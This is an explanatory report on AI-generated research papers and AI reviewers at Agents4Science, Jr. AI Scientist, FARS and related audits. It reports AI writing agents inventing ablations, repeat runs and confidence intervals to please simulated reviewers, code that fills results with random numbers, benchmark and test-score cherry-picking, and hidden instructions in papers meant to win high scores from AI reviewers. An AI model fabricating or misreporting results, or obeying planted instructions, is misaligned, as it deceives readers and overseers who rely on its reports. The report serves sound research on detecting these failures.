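Gemini, the most generous of the three reviewers, gave submission 309 a 1, the lowest possible mark. It did so at least partly because the paper cited a model called "GPT-5-2025-08-07", which Gemini wrongly treated as fictional. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a month before the submission deadline, and the organisers were using it to review the same papers. Gemini's training data probably ended before the release. The outside analysis nevertheless describes Gemini's objection as good fact-checking.

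*Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a blog post about the project by the analysis's author, says that one AI tool collected the reviews, a second analysed them and a third turned the results into slides. That makes it less surprising that the analysis repeated the mistake. Its counts of scores are probably more reliable than its judgements about who was right.

The AI and human reviewers agreed on some papers. The accepted paper described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* tested a way of detecting jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The method involved sending the model the same prompt several times and treating widely varying answers as a warning. It failed because well-trained models refuse such prompts in similar words each time, so the answers vary too little to trigger the warning. Both AI and human reviewers considered this negative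 result worth publishing, and the human expert called it "a clear and reproducible failure mode".

### What the reference check could establish

The organisers used software to check for invented references instead of relying on reviewers to find them. The software extracted the title and other details of each reference and searched the web for a match. If it found none, it flagged the reference as possibly invented, and the organisers posted a notice with examples on the paper's public review page. The software flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers, or about 56%.

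A flag means only that the search found no match. CSPaper, which offers a similar tool, warns in *Reference Validity Check* that an "unverified" reference is not necessarily fake. Incomplete details, unusual formatting, an obscure venue or an old source can prevent a match.

Even a small error rate could make the software flag many papers by mistake, because one flag is enough to put a paper in the problematic group. Suppose every paper has 40 real references and the software has a 2% chance of failing to find each one. It would find all 40 in about 45% of papers (0.98⁴⁰) and flag the other 55%, close to the 56% flagged at Agents4Science, even though none of the references were invented. With an error rate of 0.2%, it would flag only about 8% of papers. Bianchi and colleagues do not report the software's error rate, so the 56% can't be read as the share of papers with invented references.

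Some references were certainly invented, however. On the conference's disclosure form, one group of authors reported that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related", and that correcting them took a lot of human work. The check can miss loosely related references, because a reference can be real and match perfectly without supporting the sentence that cites it. Researchers have since found invented references that reviewers missed at much larger conferences too.

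The organisers ran a second automated check for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, such as text telling them to give a high score. It found such instructions in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

### The organisers' code audits

Agents4Science also had Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, audit submitted code. These audits probably came too late to affect the decisions. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) listed 5 October as the decision date, and two of the audit reports are dated 14 October. Bianchi and colleagues do not discuss the audits in their account of the conference.

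One of them, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, concerns a paper about using a language model to discover new catalysts. The paper reports results from density functional theory (DFT), a method for calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Claude Code found no working code for these calculations in the submitted files. The submitted code instead filled in energies with random numbers, under a comment that read "Mock DFT results for demonstration".

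The random numbers cannot explain the published results either. According to the manuscript, 82% of the proposed catalysts were stable, defined as having an instability value below 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The screening function drew this value at random between 0 and 0.2, so on average 25% of candidates would have passed. A second function would have passed about half. The figures used data files that the program could not produce.

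The auditor concluded that the results came from somewhere other than the submitted code, possibly from different code, manual calculation or fabrication, and recommended asking the authors for the real code and the output files. Any audit that relies on what authors choose to submit has this limit, because missing code and missing experiments can look the same. Some of the auditor's evidence was also weaker than it looked. The auditor objected that the program returned three ready-made candidates when the manuscript claimed more than 250, but it did so only if the user had not supplied a password for GPT-4.

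Auditors make false accusations as well. In the *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, Claude Code correctly noted that the submitted files contained no experimental results. But it also listed as a critical problem that the code called for two nonexistent models, "gpt-5" and "o3", when both were real OpenAI models. Gemini had made the same mistake about GPT-5 in its review of submission 309, so a second AI system does not necessarily provide an independent check.

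Other audits were more favourable. Claude Code considered the code for submission 197, a simulation of groups of agents, complete and apparently able to produce results, although Agents4Science's audit lists missing experimental data as a problem. For submission 157, a case study of one person working with an AI system, it found that the code matched the authors' description. Claude Code's main concern in Agents4Science's report was the research design, which a reviewer with only the manuscript could also have questioned.

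### An audit of 54 papers

A later and more systematic audit, *FABSCORE* by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, examined all 27 accepted papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones. Claude Code extracted every numerical result and figure from each paper as a separate claim, then compared each claim with the code and any stored logs. It ran the experiment if reading the files was not enough.

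Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly than usual, to mean any conflict between paper and code, including programming mistakes and wrongly implemented formulas. They found at least one fabrication in 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%) and in 22 of the 27 rejected ones (81.5%). Review may have filtered out some of the worst papers, but with samples this small, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven even if acceptance were unrelated to these conflicts.

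Submission 220, for example, reports a success rate of 85.5%, defining success as reaching a task's goal within a set number of steps. The evaluation script generated this number, which looks ordinary in a table, by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting successes.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the AI reviewers had questioned the same claims. The 38 papers with conflicts contained 1,027 affected claims, and the AI reviewers had questioned 142 of them.

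| Where the conflict was | Claims affected | Questioned in an AI review | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experimental procedure | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Reported result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| Total | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

The AI reviewers did worst on experimental procedures, where the manuscript can describe a sensible experiment that the code does not carry out. They mostly found problems by reading the manuscript. Of the 49 reviews that questioned at least one of these claims, 63.3% did so because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% (two reviews) did so because the text did not match the code.

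The overall detection rate of 13.8% is measured per claim, not per fault. One faulty script can affect every number in a large table, and the 38 papers had an average of 27 affected claims each. Overlooking one such script could count as dozens of misses for the AI reviewers, and one general complaint could count as dozens of hits. The rate also depends on a language model's judgment of whether a review had questioned a claim.

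The conflicts themselves are better established. Six people with AI research experience checked Claude Code's findings in 30 papers, ten of them from Agents4Science, and confirmed 142 of 144. They did not look for conflicts that Claude Code had missed, so the true number could be higher. The audit also could not cover the 21 accepted papers without available code. Chen and colleagues compared their findings only with the AI reviews, so it is unknown how many of the conflicts in the 16 accepted papers the human experts had suspected.

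## Jr. AI Scientist: conference reviews beside the authors' own check

Agents4Science rejected three papers from Jr. AI Scientist, a system from the University of Tokyo. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) reprints all nine AI reviews of these papers, along with the team's own check of newer versions against the code and results. It also describes how requests from simulated reviewers led the system to invent experiments.

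### From a published paper to a new one

The system starts from one published paper, its source files and its code. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes ways to overcome them. Claude Code implements a proposal, then has up to 50 attempts to make it outperform the published method. After the first success, the system runs ablation studies, and a writing agent produces an eight-page paper. The developers went through about ten ideas for each one that worked, and filtered some out by hand.

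Two of the three starting papers, LoCoOp and GL-MCM, were the developers' own. Both are about detecting images that belong to none of a model's classes. The third, Min-K%++, is about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

Stopping at the first success favours lucky results. A change that makes no real difference has a 50% chance of beating the baseline in one comparison, but a 99.9% chance of beating it at least once in ten independent comparisons. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements may be chance findings that would not carry over to other datasets.

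### What the conference reviewers wrote

On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the LoCoOp paper received a 3, a 5 and a 3, the GL-MCM paper three 3s, and the Min-K%++ paper a 2 and two 3s. No paper averaged the 4.0 required for a human expert to read it, so all nine reviews came from language models. One more point from any reviewer would have brought the LoCoOp paper to the threshold.

Miyai and colleagues summarize the reviewers' criticism in four points, all of which they accept. The gains over the baseline were small, the novelty was modest, the papers compared their methods with too few others, and the theoretical justification was shallow.

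Seven of the nine reviews object to missing error bars, missing significance tests or experiments run only once. Reviewers of the GL-MCM paper complained that the experiments used as few as 100 images per dataset. One noticed that the paper claimed "consistent improvements" although one of its two performance measures got worse on a set of scene photographs.

The Min-K%++ paper drew the most serious objections. One reviewer found errors in its formulas. Two reviewers noticed that it had applied the full method to one language model and a simplified version to the other, which made its comparison of the two architectures invalid.

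The AI reviewers were therefore reasonably good at finding weaknesses visible in the manuscript. Only one came close to asking whether the experiments had taken place. This reviewer wrote that the AI-generated nature of the LoCoOp paper "raises questions about the validity of experimental claims", but named no claim to check.

### What the developers found in the files

The developers checked three newer, unedited manuscripts against the code and the results. They found four kinds of problem, but no invented references and no methods that exploited the test data.

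Some citations were irrelevant. In the LoCoOp paper, for example, a passage on generating artificial outliers cites an article on quantile estimation, a topic in statistics. The writing agent had chosen new references from summaries of their abstracts, which often contain too little information to judge whether a reference fits.

Some method descriptions were unclear or wrong. The Min-K%++ paper has "Multi-Scale" in its title and gives an equation for analysing scores at three scales. The code included this step as an option, but the experiment did not use it.

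The papers also contain conclusions that their figures do not support. The Min-K%++ paper describes "dramatic" changes in two histograms that the developers could hardly tell apart. A figure caption in the LoCoOp paper compares two versions of the method, but the figure shows only one.

Finally, the papers described supporting experiments that the system had never run. The LoCoOp paper falsely reported that the system had also tried a second way of scoring images. The GL-MCM paper described a comparison of two formulas for weighting parts of an image and referred readers to the appendix for details, but there were no results and the appendix was empty.

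In other cases, a paper misdescribed real results. One row of the LoCoOp paper's ablation table supposedly shows the effect of keeping the weights of two training penalties fixed instead of lowering them over time, but the system had actually reversed the schedule.

The GL-MCM paper reports identical results with and without a component called "spatial correlation". The full method did not use this component, so both results came from the same program, but the paper says they match because other parts of the method already capture the spatial structure. A careful reader might have become suspicious, because the results agree to the last digit and the method section never introduces the component.

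### How far the two lists overlap

| Fault | AI reviewers, earlier versions | Developers, newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains | Named | Outside the scope of the check |
| Modest novelty | Named | Outside the scope of the check |
| Too few comparisons with other methods | Named | Noted in one paper |
| Shallow theory | Named | Noted in one paper |
| Single runs or no error bars | Named in seven reviews | Found invented repeat runs in one paper |
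| Irrelevant citations | Not named | Named |
| Unclear or wrong description of the method | Named formula errors and missing details | Named, including the unused step |
| Claims that the figures do not support | Not named | Named |
| Experiments that the system never ran | Not named | Named |

The two four-point summaries have almost nothing in common. The full reviews and the developers' margin notes overlap a little more, mainly on missing comparisons, theory and unclear methods. They differ partly because the conference reviewers had to decide whether the papers deserved acceptance, while the developers deliberately ignored that question and looked for false or misleading statements.

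The reviewers also noticed that the newer GL-MCM paper still claims consistent improvements on every dataset, although its table still shows a decline on the scene photographs, from 93.1% to 91.5%. The developers apparently missed this contradiction, as their notes on the paper do not mention it.

However, the conference reviewers and Miyai and colleagues read different versions of the papers, so a fault the reviewers did not mention may not have been in the version they read. Miyai and colleagues say that the reviews mostly apply to the newer papers too. This claim is most convincing for GL-MCM, because the method has the same name in both versions and the overall results are practically identical. The newer LoCoOp paper also keeps the method's name but reports much larger gains. The newer Min-K%++ paper proposes a different method, so detailed objections to the earlier method do not apply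 to it.

### Weaknesses that disappeared from the manuscripts

More worryingly, the newer manuscripts no longer show several weaknesses that reviewers could see in the earlier papers, although the experiments still had those weaknesses.

Reviewers of the earlier LoCoOp paper complained about single runs and missing error bars. The newer one reports three runs with different random seeds, statistically significant improvements and a 95% confidence interval for each dataset, but the system had run the experiment only once. Each invented interval contains the improvement shown in the main results table, so a reader who compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

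One reviewer of the earlier paper had also missed results for more than one training image per class in the main text. The newer manuscript reports that the system used 16 images per class, but it actually used one, according to the developers' note.

The small test samples are harder to notice in the GL-MCM paper, which gives the full size of the ImageNet validation set (50,000 images) but does not mention that the experiment used only a subset.

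Readers can still infer the sample sizes from the results. The main table gives the false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that a method wrongly accepts as familiar, for each of four datasets. The new method's rates are 14.0%, 22.0%, 32.0% and 51.0%, all whole numbers, which suggests 100 images per dataset. The baseline's rates are 17.2%, 28.4%, 36.6% and 57.6%, all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500. A reviewer of the earlier version mentioned samples of 100 to 500 images, so the system probably tested the two methods on samples of different sizes.

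With so few images, the difference between the two average rates has a standard error of roughly 2.4 percentage points, if the samples are independent. The reported improvement of 5.2 points could be real, but it is much less convincing if the system kept trying until it found an improvement. The ablation study compares settings whose average rates differ by as little as 0.25 points, or one image in 400.

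There is no sign that the developers fed the conference reviews back into the system. But the system had its own simulated reviewers, whose feedback may well have included similar requests.

### Ablation studies invented on request

The simulated reviewers are based on GPT-4o and fill in the NeurIPS review form. The system revises its draft over three rounds in response to their comments and other kinds of feedback.

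During development, a simulated reviewer might object that the ablation studies were not thorough enough. The writing agent often responded by adding ablation studies that the system had never run, and the review score went up. The experimental stage was already over, so the agent could only decline the request or make up results. The simulated reviewer had no access to the result files that would have exposed the fabrication.

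The developers tried two main remedies. They added an instruction to the revision prompt, partly in capitals, not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for something unavailable. They also gave the writing agent structured summaries of every experiment, with its settings and outcomes. The summaries were particularly important because the agent tended not to follow the instruction when it lacked enough correct information to write about. The software also converted the ablation results into finished tables, which reduced copying errors.

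These measures were not enough to prevent invented experiments and statistics in the newer papers. Miyai and colleagues found that fabrications tended to occur in ablations and further analysis rather than in the main results, where they would be easier to notice.

Other instructions may have made matters worse. The prompt for generating feedback includes an instruction to check for falsification, but also one to make claims "more compelling" instead of flagging them as overstated. The writing guidelines require truthful reporting but forbid a limitations section. An agent that follows these instructions could easily produce the exaggerated readings of figures that the developers criticised.

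Two of the three reviewers of the earlier LoCoOp paper praised its ablation studies. It is unclear whether those ablations were genuine, but the praise helps explain why adding more ablations raises a paper's score.

### How a batch gave away the answer

The developers caught another serious mistake during development, while the system was trying to improve GL-MCM. This method uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to separate familiar images (those that belong to one of a given list of classes) from unfamiliar ones without any training. It gives each image a score. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the scores rank a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one in the right order. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

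Programs usually process images in groups called batches. By convention in this field, the evaluation script processes all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones, so each batch contains only one kind. Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly wrote methods that normalised values within a batch or used other batch statistics. Those statistics depend on which kind of image the batch contains, so they can leak the correct answer into every image's score.

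An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose familiar images score 0.6 on average and unfamiliar ones 0.5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two groups overlap heavily, and the AUROC is about 64%. If the program replaces each score with the average of its batch of 100 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.02 and the AUROC rises above 99.9%. The improvement comes from pooling evidence across 100 images that all have the same correct answer, and the program is no better at judging a single image. In practice, familiar and unfamiliar images would arrive mixed together or one at a time, so the advantage would disappear.

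Some batch statistics would not help in this way. For example, subtracting the batch average from each score would remove the difference between the groups. But a system that keeps changing its code until the result beats the baseline will tend to keep the versions that leak the answer.

Miyai and colleagues say that human experts can immediately recognise the mistake. In the code, an expert would see one loop for familiar images, another for unfamiliar images, and a batch statistic inside the scoring function. A manuscript might mention only that the method normalises scores within each batch, which sounds harmless because batch normalisation is a standard technique. A reviewer would need to know how evaluation scripts in this field arrange the images, and realise why that matters here, to object. If the manuscript left out the normalisation, even an expert's only clue would be a surprisingly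 good result.

### High scores for papers with false claims

The developers also used DeepReviewer, an AI model designed to assess papers as an expert reviewer would, to score the three papers that looked best among several their system had generated. The three averaged 5.75. Averages for public papers from five other systems ranged from 2.75 for AI Scientist-v2 to 4.50 for Zochi. The selection may have raised the 5.75 average, although Miyai and colleagues point out that the papers other developers make public are often hand-picked too.

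DeepReviewer also rated the three chosen papers highest for soundness, at 2.75 compared with 1.67 for the AI Scientist-v2 papers. The three may well deserve to rank higher, since they build on working research code and harder tasks. But one contained invented repeat runs and confidence intervals, and another had a title naming a step that the experiment had not used.

The developers consider the DeepReviewer scores unbiased because the system did not use DeepReviewer when revising its drafts. However, revisions made in response to one AI reviewer can also raise scores from another. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a newer system revises its papers in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, and these revisions also raised the papers' acceptance rate from a second AI reviewer, Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The evaluation also includes an integrity audit, which tests whether the claimed scores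 are reproducible and whether the code matches the method described in the paper.

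## FARS: human reviewers who were given the code and logs

In the earlier cases, reviewers judged a manuscript and somebody else checked the files. The AI company Analemma recruited volunteers to do both. It gave them papers by FARS (Fully Automated Research System), its AI scientist system, along with each paper's code, logs and raw results. In *FARS*, Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the volunteers' findings and argue that ordinary peer review would have missed the most serious problems.

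### 166 papers, good and bad

FARS ran for 417 hours in early 2026 and produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Analemma suggested nine topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, but the system could go beyond them, and did so in 94 of the papers. Nobody intervened while a project was under way. Analemma published all the papers and kept the proposal, plan, code, logs and results for each. The system discarded weak ideas before testing them, so the papers don't represent everything it proposed.

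Each FARS paper is short and tests a single hypothesis. Some agents search the literature and draft a proposal, others turn it into an ordered list of experiments, and others run the experiments one at a time and store the results. Before drafting, an analysis agent links each planned claim to the files that support it. A writing agent produces the manuscript, and the system checks the manuscript's references and compares its numbers with the files. Jr. AI Scientist's developers had adopted some similar safeguards after their writing agent invented ablation studies. FARS's reviewers were therefore looking for faults that remained after automated checks.

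### What the form asked for

Analemma advertised for reviewers on social media, received 583 applications and selected 88 people. Most were doctoral students, and all had reviewed before. Fifty-five of them wrote at least one review. They chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper, and submitted 284 reviews between 21 March and 12 April. Tang and colleagues excluded two of these, one because it duplicated a review of another paper and one because it discussed a paper that FARS had not written. The remaining 282 reviews cover 140 papers, 45 of which had only one reviewer.

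The review form has the same score fields as ICLR's. Reviewers were told not to mark papers down for being short, and to count rigorously refuting a hypothesis as a real contribution.

The main addition was an "AI Integrity Audit", which rested on the premise that reviewers cannot assume good faith when an AI system has written the paper. It required them to check the manuscript's claims against the code, logs and raw output, and it listed eight kinds of fault to look for:

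- references that do not exist or do not support the claim
- fabricated or untraceable results
- false claims of novelty
- methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code
- mathematical or logical errors
- internal contradictions
- experimental designs that bias the outcome
- fluent language that covers up a lack of understanding

Reviewers were to record a formal violation only if something was deceptive or contradicted the files. For example, reporting a number that the logs contradicted was a violation, but testing a method on too few datasets was an ordinary weakness. A garbled author name in an otherwise genuine reference was not a violation either.

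Reviewers also had to disclose any use of language models. They reported using them in 210 of the 282 reviews (74.5%), mostly to polish the language or summarise. Tang and colleagues count reviews rather than reviewers, so the share of reviewers who used a model could be higher or lower.

The panel was not fully independent of Analemma. Two of the 55 listed reviewers work there and are among the five people who wrote the report on FARS, which does not give separate figures for their reviews. The ratings show no obvious sign that these ties made the panel lenient.

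### Mostly low ratings

Reviewers could give a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Tang and colleagues report.

| Overall rating | Reviews | Share of all reviews | Reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% | 10 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 121 | 42.9% | 27 (22.3%) |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% | 9 (10.2%) |
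| 6 | 50 | 17.7% | 1 (2.0%) |
| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 282 | 100% | 47 (16.7%) |

The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Of the 140 papers, 16 averaged 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged 6.

On a scale of 1 to 4, presentation scored 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00. Presentation seems to have mattered least for the overall rating. Its correlation with the rating was 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution.

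Most of the criticism could apply to any machine-learning paper. About 93% of the reviews criticized the experiments, including all 50 that gave a score of 6. Nearly half cited too few datasets or too narrow a domain, and about three in ten mentioned missing ablations or weak baselines.

Recorded violations were far more common in reviews with low ratings. Tang and colleagues infer that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds an invented result has good reason to lower the rating, so the same pattern could appear even if violations were just as common in papers that looked strong. Reviewers who liked a paper may also have searched its files less thoroughly.

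### What the integrity check found

Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to sort the problems described in the reviews into the eight categories. It found at least one such problem in 124 reviews (44.0%), while only 47 reviews recorded a formal violation. The table gives its counts for the six most common categories. Tang and colleagues do not record whether reviewers found a fault in the PDF or only in the files, so the last column is based on how the review standard defines each category.

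| Fault | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | 64 (22.7%) | 22 | Manuscript for an unfair comparison, logs for suppressed runs |
| Internal contradictions | 37 (13.1%) | 19 | Manuscript |
| Empty or overconfident language | 31 (11.0%) | 4 | Manuscript |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist or do not match the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 | Literature or code |
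| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 (7.4%) | 16 | Logs and result files |
| Invented or misused references | 16 (5.7%) | 13 | Literature |

The other two categories were false claims of novelty, which a reviewer usually needs to know the literature to spot, and mathematical or logical errors, which an expert can often find in the manuscript. Only 2.5% of reviews mentioned mathematical or logical errors.

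The third column counts the reviews that mentioned each fault and also recorded a violation, whichever fault led to the violation. Its six figures add up to 94, twice the number of reviews that recorded a violation, so many of those reviews must appear in several rows. For example, a reviewer who recorded a violation over a fabricated result and also complained about an unfair comparison would count in both rows. Tang and colleagues read the column as a measure of how seriously reviewers took each fault. On that reading, reviewers almost always treated a mismatch between paper and code as a violation (20 of 22) and rarely treated bad language as one (4 of 31), a difference that is probably real.

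Tang and colleagues also write that the audit "reliably" caught the most serious faults. Their table cannot support this, because it lists only faults that a reviewer noticed.

Reviewers seem to have missed other violations. The 47 reviews that recorded a violation cover 39 papers, so at most eight papers had a violation recorded by more than one reviewer. Yet 84% of all reviews were of papers with at least two reviewers, so probably one reviewer often recorded a violation while another, with the same files, recorded none. In those cases, either the second reviewer overlooked something or the first was mistaken.

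The share of papers with a recorded violation (27.9%) is also much lower than in Chen and colleagues' automated audit of Agents4Science papers, which found conflicts with the code in 70%. That audit used a broader definition and covered other systems, and FARS's own checks may have removed some conflicts. But the automated auditor also compared every numerical result with the code, which would be a lot of work for a volunteer reviewer.

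### Three papers rated 6, 6 and 4

Reviewers almost never gave a high rating to a paper in which they recorded a violation, but reviewers of the same paper could disagree. Tang and colleagues list three papers as representative. Each received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer raised an integrity concern about one of them. Analemma later posted all three publicly after its staff checked them and made minor edits, so the public versions may differ slightly from those the reviewers read.

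*NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that raised the concern, proposes a way to choose which 9 of a language model's 36 layers should keep full attention. Full attention lets the model weigh every earlier token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, which takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long. Sliding-window attention takes less because it covers only the most recent tokens, in this case 2,048. The system switched one layer at a time to full attention, measured how much better the model predicted known answers, and chose the nine layers with the largest improvement.

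The resulting model answered 64.6% of 500 questions about long conversations correctly. It scored 54.2% with nine evenly spaced layers and 38.2% with nine layers chosen by LightTransfer, a rival method. Two reviewers gave the paper a 6. Tang and colleagues report that one review "flagged artifact-level integrity concerns" but do not say what the concerns were.

A reader can find two other problems from what the manuscript discloses, without opening any files. The system took the 54.2% from another paper instead of measuring it, so some of the difference could come from how the two tests were run. It also ran LightTransfer with 10 opening tokens always visible instead of the method's default of 100.

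The control experiment has a more basic fault. It was meant to check that the scores identify layers that need long-range attention, rather than layers that are sensitive to any change. The system repeated the scoring with prompts of about 1,500 tokens and got a very different ranking of the layers, which the paper presents as support for its method. But these prompts fit inside the 2,048-token window, where the two kinds of attention are equivalent, as the manuscript acknowledges. Switching a layer should therefore change almost nothing, so the short-prompt ranking would be mostly noise and would probably differ from the long-prompt ranking whatever the scores measured.

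Another of the three papers, *Output-Space Allocation Costs for Calibration-Guided LLM Compression* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), modifies ROCKET, a method for shrinking language models. ROCKET sets how much to compress each layer by measuring the error that compression causes in the layer's weights. FARS measured the error in the layer's output instead. When a model was compressed to half its size, this version averaged 53.1% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 52.3% for the original method. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 53.0 to 61.5.

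Tang and colleagues write that reviewers praised this as a "clean single-change test". But according to the posted manuscript, the new error measure changes both how the method divides the compression among the layers and the settings used to compress each layer. The best setting differed in 96.6% of the combinations of layer and compression level. One could regard both changes as results of a single decision, but the experiment cannot show which of them affected the accuracy, and the paper's title credits only the division among layers. The reviewers who praised the test either overlooked this explanation or, if Analemma's staff added it after the review, missed the second change in the code.

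The third paper, *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), shows that a visible design fault does not always undermine the conclusion. Some language models make better use of documents near the end of a long prompt, so an existing method moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end and repeats this five times. FARS tested whether correcting the attention scores for each document's position would make one round enough. On one of two models, the correction raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, but five rounds without it reached 70.7%.

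The system disclosed in the manuscript that it had tuned the correction on the same questions it used for the final test. This usually makes a method look better than it is, so the gain of nearly nine points may be overstated. But the correction fell well short even with this advantage, so the negative result, which the reviewers liked, still holds for that model.

### Could ordinary reviewers have found these faults?

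Tang and colleagues write that the integrity audit "exposes problems that ordinary peer review cannot". They did not test this, since no comparable group reviewed the same papers without the files. They also write that reviewers checked every claim against the files. The form required this check, but the requirement does not show how thoroughly the 55 volunteer reviewers carried it out.

The manuscript or the literature is enough to find many of the faults in the table, so the claim that reviewers needed the code and logs is too strong for those faults. The faults most likely to need the files for confirmation are fabricated results and descriptions that do not match the code. Between 22 and 43 of the 282 reviews (8% to 15%) mention at least one of these, depending on how many mention both. Even that range may be slightly too high, because the second category includes baselines that do not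 exist in the literature, which reviewers can discover without the code.

Lei Mao's blog post *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* (2026) shows how much an expert can learn from the manuscript alone. It examines another FARS paper, about "Cap-and-Spill", a method for speeding up mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. The program needs data blocks of a fixed size, so the baseline reserves space for 43 tokens per expert, the worst case, and fills the unused places with zeros. Cap-and-Spill sends up to 16 tokens in a first pass and any overflow in a second.

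Mao could not see from the description how this would save time. The second pass also needs a fixed amount of space, and in the worst case the overflow is 43 − 16 = 27 tokens. The two passes together would therefore need 43 places per expert, the same number as the baseline.

Mao then gave this objection to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to examine the code. Claude attributed the whole speed-up to defects in the baseline. For example, the baseline made the CPU and GPU wait for each other 17 times, compared with 4 for Cap-and-Spill, and set aside new memory on every call. Claude also found that the second pass had room for only 16 tokens instead of 27, so the program would lose some tokens without warning. The objection may have steered Claude towards this explanation, and Mao does not mention checking it by running a corrected baseline. Still, an ordinary reviewer with only the manuscript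 could have raised the same objection and asked for the code, where Claude found a likely cause.

The closest thing to a review of the same papers without the code and logs is a set of AI-generated reviews. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, analysed reviews that PaperReview.ai, also known as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, produced for the first 103 FARS papers. It gave 75.7% of the papers between 5 and 6 out of 10. Papers that scored below 5 drew more complaints about missing related work, insufficient statistics and weak baselines. The human reviewers also often criticised weak baselines. Pal and Mueller do not report how often the AI reviews flagged possible fabrication.

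Tang and colleagues used the same AI reviewer on 165 FARS papers, and it gave them an average score of 5.00. Human reviewers covered 140 of the papers and gave an average of 3.23. The violations they found in the files explain little of this gap, because the 235 human reviews that recorded no violation still averaged about 3.40. The human reviewers were probably harsher mainly for other reasons, such as a stricter view of what counts as a contribution. Measuring what the files add would require comparable reviewers to judge the same papers with and without them, as other researchers have arranged.

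## The same papers judged with and without code and logs

All of FARS's reviewers had the code and logs, so we can't tell from their reviews how much the files helped. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested this by asking an AI auditor whether a research project contained a particular fault, once with only the manuscript and once with the code and logs as well. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the files. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

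The projects came from two open-source AI scientist systems: The AI Scientist-v2, which wrote the workshop paper on compositional regularization, and Agent Laboratory, which can work alone or with human feedback. Before testing the auditor, the researchers tested both systems for four faults that human researchers also commit.

### A task with known answers

An AI scientist system can make its method look better than it is by choosing easy benchmarks, letting information from the test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric is most flattering, or running many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. These faults are hard to prove on an ordinary research problem because a system might choose a dataset for being popular rather than easy, and a language model may have seen a well-known test set during its training.

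Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning, in which a hidden rule labels each row of coloured shapes "accept" or "reject". A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. No language model could have memorised the answers, and the researchers knew how hard each dataset was and what score was attainable.

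The preprint *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how AI research systems choose benchmarks. The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and shuffled the list for every run. Each system had to choose four, and could see only each dataset's name and the best previous accuracy, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels. When the researchers removed the previous scores, so that it could not tell easy datasets from hard ones, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. A random choice would produce that set about once in 4,845 runs.

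The test for misused metrics used two equally reasonable measures. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape, and colour-weighted accuracy to rows with more colours. The researchers could lower one score more than the other by mislabelling some of the test rows that contained all four shapes, or all four colours. A system that chose its metric to make its results look better would report only the higher score.

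Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended mostly on how its instructions were worded. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted measure first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the other measure would have made the results look better. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as training loss. Neither pattern looks like deliberate selection, but a reader of only the finished paper would not know that the system had ignored its instructions.

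The results were much worse for selective reporting. Both systems use a language model to choose which experiment to build on or report. Sound practice is to choose between versions of a method using validation data and keep the test data for a single final measurement. The researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects, whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score and vice versa. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before.

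| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
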